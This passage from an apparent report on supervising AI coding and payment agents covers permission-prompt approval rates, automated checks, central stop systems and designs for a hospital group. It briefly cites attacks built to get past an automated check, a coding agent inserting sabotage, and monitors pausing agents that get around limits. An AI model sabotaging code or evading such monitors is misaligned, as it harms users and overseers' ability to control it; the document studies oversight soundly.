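A developer who supervises one coding agent is about as close to a software agent's actions as anyone can get. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show the developer the exact command in a permission prompt and wait for approval before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts.

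Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct. To find out whether it was, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. They recorded whether the tester approved it, though approving it had no effect. They also tested the same commands on an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky.

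In Anthropic's totals, the testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, and the automated check blocked it 89 percent of the time.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the check and the tester had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the check alone. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

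The testers were close to the action, but they worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. A developer with a real project at stake might check more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product and wants it to interrupt people less. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

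The check is not reliable enough to work alone on everything. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past it, the check missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan contains less detail than a command, but it is closer to the purpose of the work, which the user knows best. Users probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds rather than because they caught a mistake. Even so, the difference suggests that people give more thought to a few decisions about what they want than to hundreds about how to do it. For the hospital group, this is a reason to ask a clerk about the rule for accepting new bank details instead of about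 every payment.

### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to around 9 percent.

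Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't prove that the user noticed an error. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about a third of interruptions, while another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became harder. How long an agent ran unattended therefore depended partly on its judgment of when it needed help. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for permission at every step by default. Anthropic began making the automated check the default in August 2026, so new users may no longer go through the same change.

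### Watching several agents at once

For *ParallelPilot*, Long and colleagues first interviewed 14 people who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Most ran two to four at once, and three was the most common number. By the fan-out formula, a person who can just keep up with three agents has to spend half as long on each one as it can run unattended. One interviewee had sent small, separate problems to 20 agents, which suggests that the limit depends heavily on the task. The interviewees sometimes missed that an agent had stalled, forgot which agent was doing what, and struggled to get back into the work after an interruption.

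Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, a record of each agent's work and a dashboard that showed which agent needed attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised one more agent at the busiest moment. They also reported less context switching, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup.

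However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or significantly better at redirecting the agents. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. It also relied on the developers' own ratings of control, so it doesn't show whether they caught more of the agents' mistakes. The tool seems to have helped people keep track of their agents more than it helped them judge or correct the work.

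Warning people about a problem may not be enough to make them act on it, either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect that a coding agent had inserted sabotage. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code.

Long and colleagues recommend making it easy for people to get from the overview to the detailed evidence. On the hospital group's dashboard, clicking the €48,000 payment could open the email that changed the bank details. Staff at the desk would still read only summaries most of the time, but checking a doubtful one would take seconds instead of the 3 minutes it takes to rebuild the context.

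### A central stop in 35 seconds

A central team doesn't need to understand each job to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job in which one of the company's models produces output. When someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI built the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails.

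The 35 seconds start when somebody makes the decision, and the time before that can be much longer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behavior, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The person who responds is therefore several layers away from what the model did.

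In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI would halt a flagged process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If they used the full half hour, the 35 seconds would be about 2 percent of the total delay. For the hospital group, faster decisions would similarly help more than a faster stop button, though a payment that leaves in the first minute would be lost in either case.

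The rule's advantage is that an overloaded team stops too much instead of too little. This works well for research, where a needless halt mostly wastes time and computing power, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. Waymo's cars also stopped when unsure, and some blocked emergency crews. If the invoice desk's system failed and froze every payment in twelve hospitals, the freeze would block fraudulent payments, but the wards might run out of gloves. The group would need a way to pay for urgent supplies by hand.

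A central stop also works only on agents that are connected to it. According to OpenAI's documentation for outside developers, its misalignment monitoring can block further work by some customers' agents but only send alerts about others, and it doesn't cover one type of connection at all. The hospital group should therefore stop each of its 60 agents once, as a drill, before it relies on being able to stop them all. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats monitoring as one of several safeguards, including closed test environments and tests of the model's behavior before wider use.

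### Comparing designs for the sixty agents

The worked numbers allow only a rough comparison of the hospital group's options. A clerk with five agents would spend 20 minutes of every hour answering questions, at 4 minutes each. Together, the twelve clerks would use as much time as four full-time staff. The central desk, at 7 minutes per question, would need almost seven people. The contractor's three employees each supervise 20 agents, which is above the ceiling of 15 even if they never need extra time for context.

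In the shared fault, each of the twelve clerks could just keep up with five agents by dropping all other work, while the five people at the desk could keep up with about 16 of their 60. Part of this difference is due to staffing, but a desk of twelve would still keep up with only about 39 agents if it handled them one by one. The clerks' advantage also depends on their needing no time to rebuild context, which is optimistic for people who do other work between questions.

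| | Clerk in each hospital | Contractor abroad | Central desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the action | Depends on whether the clerk opens the logs | The same | Mostly summaries and alerts |
| Closeness to the purpose | High | Low at first, higher with a fixed hospital | Low for each hospital |
| A fraud across several hospitals | Each clerk sees one odd payment | Visible if staff compare notes | Easiest to see |
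| A fault in every agent | Twelve people solve it twelve times | Three people are overwhelmed | One fix for all, if the desk looks for the common cause |
| Likely failure | Approving out of habit | Long queues | Missing an error that looks normal in a summary |

None of the three designs does well in every row, which is why it may help to combine them. In a mixed design, a local owner in each hospital would know the task and answer questions about particular suppliers and deliveries. A central desk would look for patterns across hospitals and could immediately freeze any agent, but would leave decisions about individual payments to the local owner. An outside reviewer would read a sample of full logs and report to someone other than the managers who run the agents.

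OpenAI already uses part of this arrangement. In July 2026 it described a central monitor that follows an agent's work from start to finish and can pause it if the agent seems to be getting around a limit. The monitor has no information about the user's purpose. The user, who knows that purpose, then reviews what happened and makes the final decision, and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

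The outside reviewer is there for errors that raise no alarm. Suppose 1 percent of payments contain a shortcut like the one with the fly, and the reviewer would recognize it in the log. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample is:

Chance = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of logs

The chance is 26 percent with 30 logs and 95 percent with 300. At half an hour per log, 300 logs take 150 hours, about a month of one person's work. The sample has to include payments nobody flagged, since flagged ones have already had some attention. The reviewer should also look at the instructions owners give their agents, because people who delegate through vague goals can get dishonest results without asking for them.

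The mixed design has weaknesses of its own. With three parties involved, each may assume that another has checked a payment. Unless the automated check handles routine cases and leaves the owners only a few questions, they could also end up like Claude Code's users, who approve 97 percent of what they see. Passi and Singh recommend a similar design, with oversight at several levels, independent review and rights to inspect the records. They argue that the people responsible need enough time, training and authority. They based this on fieldwork and earlier research, and did not compare such an arrangement with a simpler one.

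| Part of the mixed design | What people have tested or observed | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Local owner | Users reject far more plans than commands, according to Anthropic. Laboratory staff found a shortcut that the output concealed | An owner catches more wrong payments than a stranger with the same log |
| Central desk | OpenAI reports halting output within 35 seconds of a decision. An automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did | A small team can decide quickly enough which agents to stop |
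| Outside reviewer | METR's staff found new weaknesses in AI companies' monitoring | Regular samples of payment logs reveal errors that nobody flagged |
| All three together | OpenAI lets a monitor pause the work and a user decide | The combination catches more than one design with the same budget |

The staffing figures are also inferences. They follow from the formula, but the 56, 4, 3 and 16 minutes are assumptions, and the experiments behind the formula used robots. The group could replace the first three with measured values by timing its agents and staff for a week. Measuring the fourth would require a drill, because an ordinary week is unlikely to include a shared fault.

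Software also makes it easy to test whether being close to a task's purpose helps. The hospital group could randomly send each flagged payment to either the local owner or the central desk, giving both the same screen and the same powers. It could plant false invoices among the payments, so that it knew the right answers for those. If owners caught 80 percent of the false invoices and the desk caught 60 percent, sending about 80 to each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.
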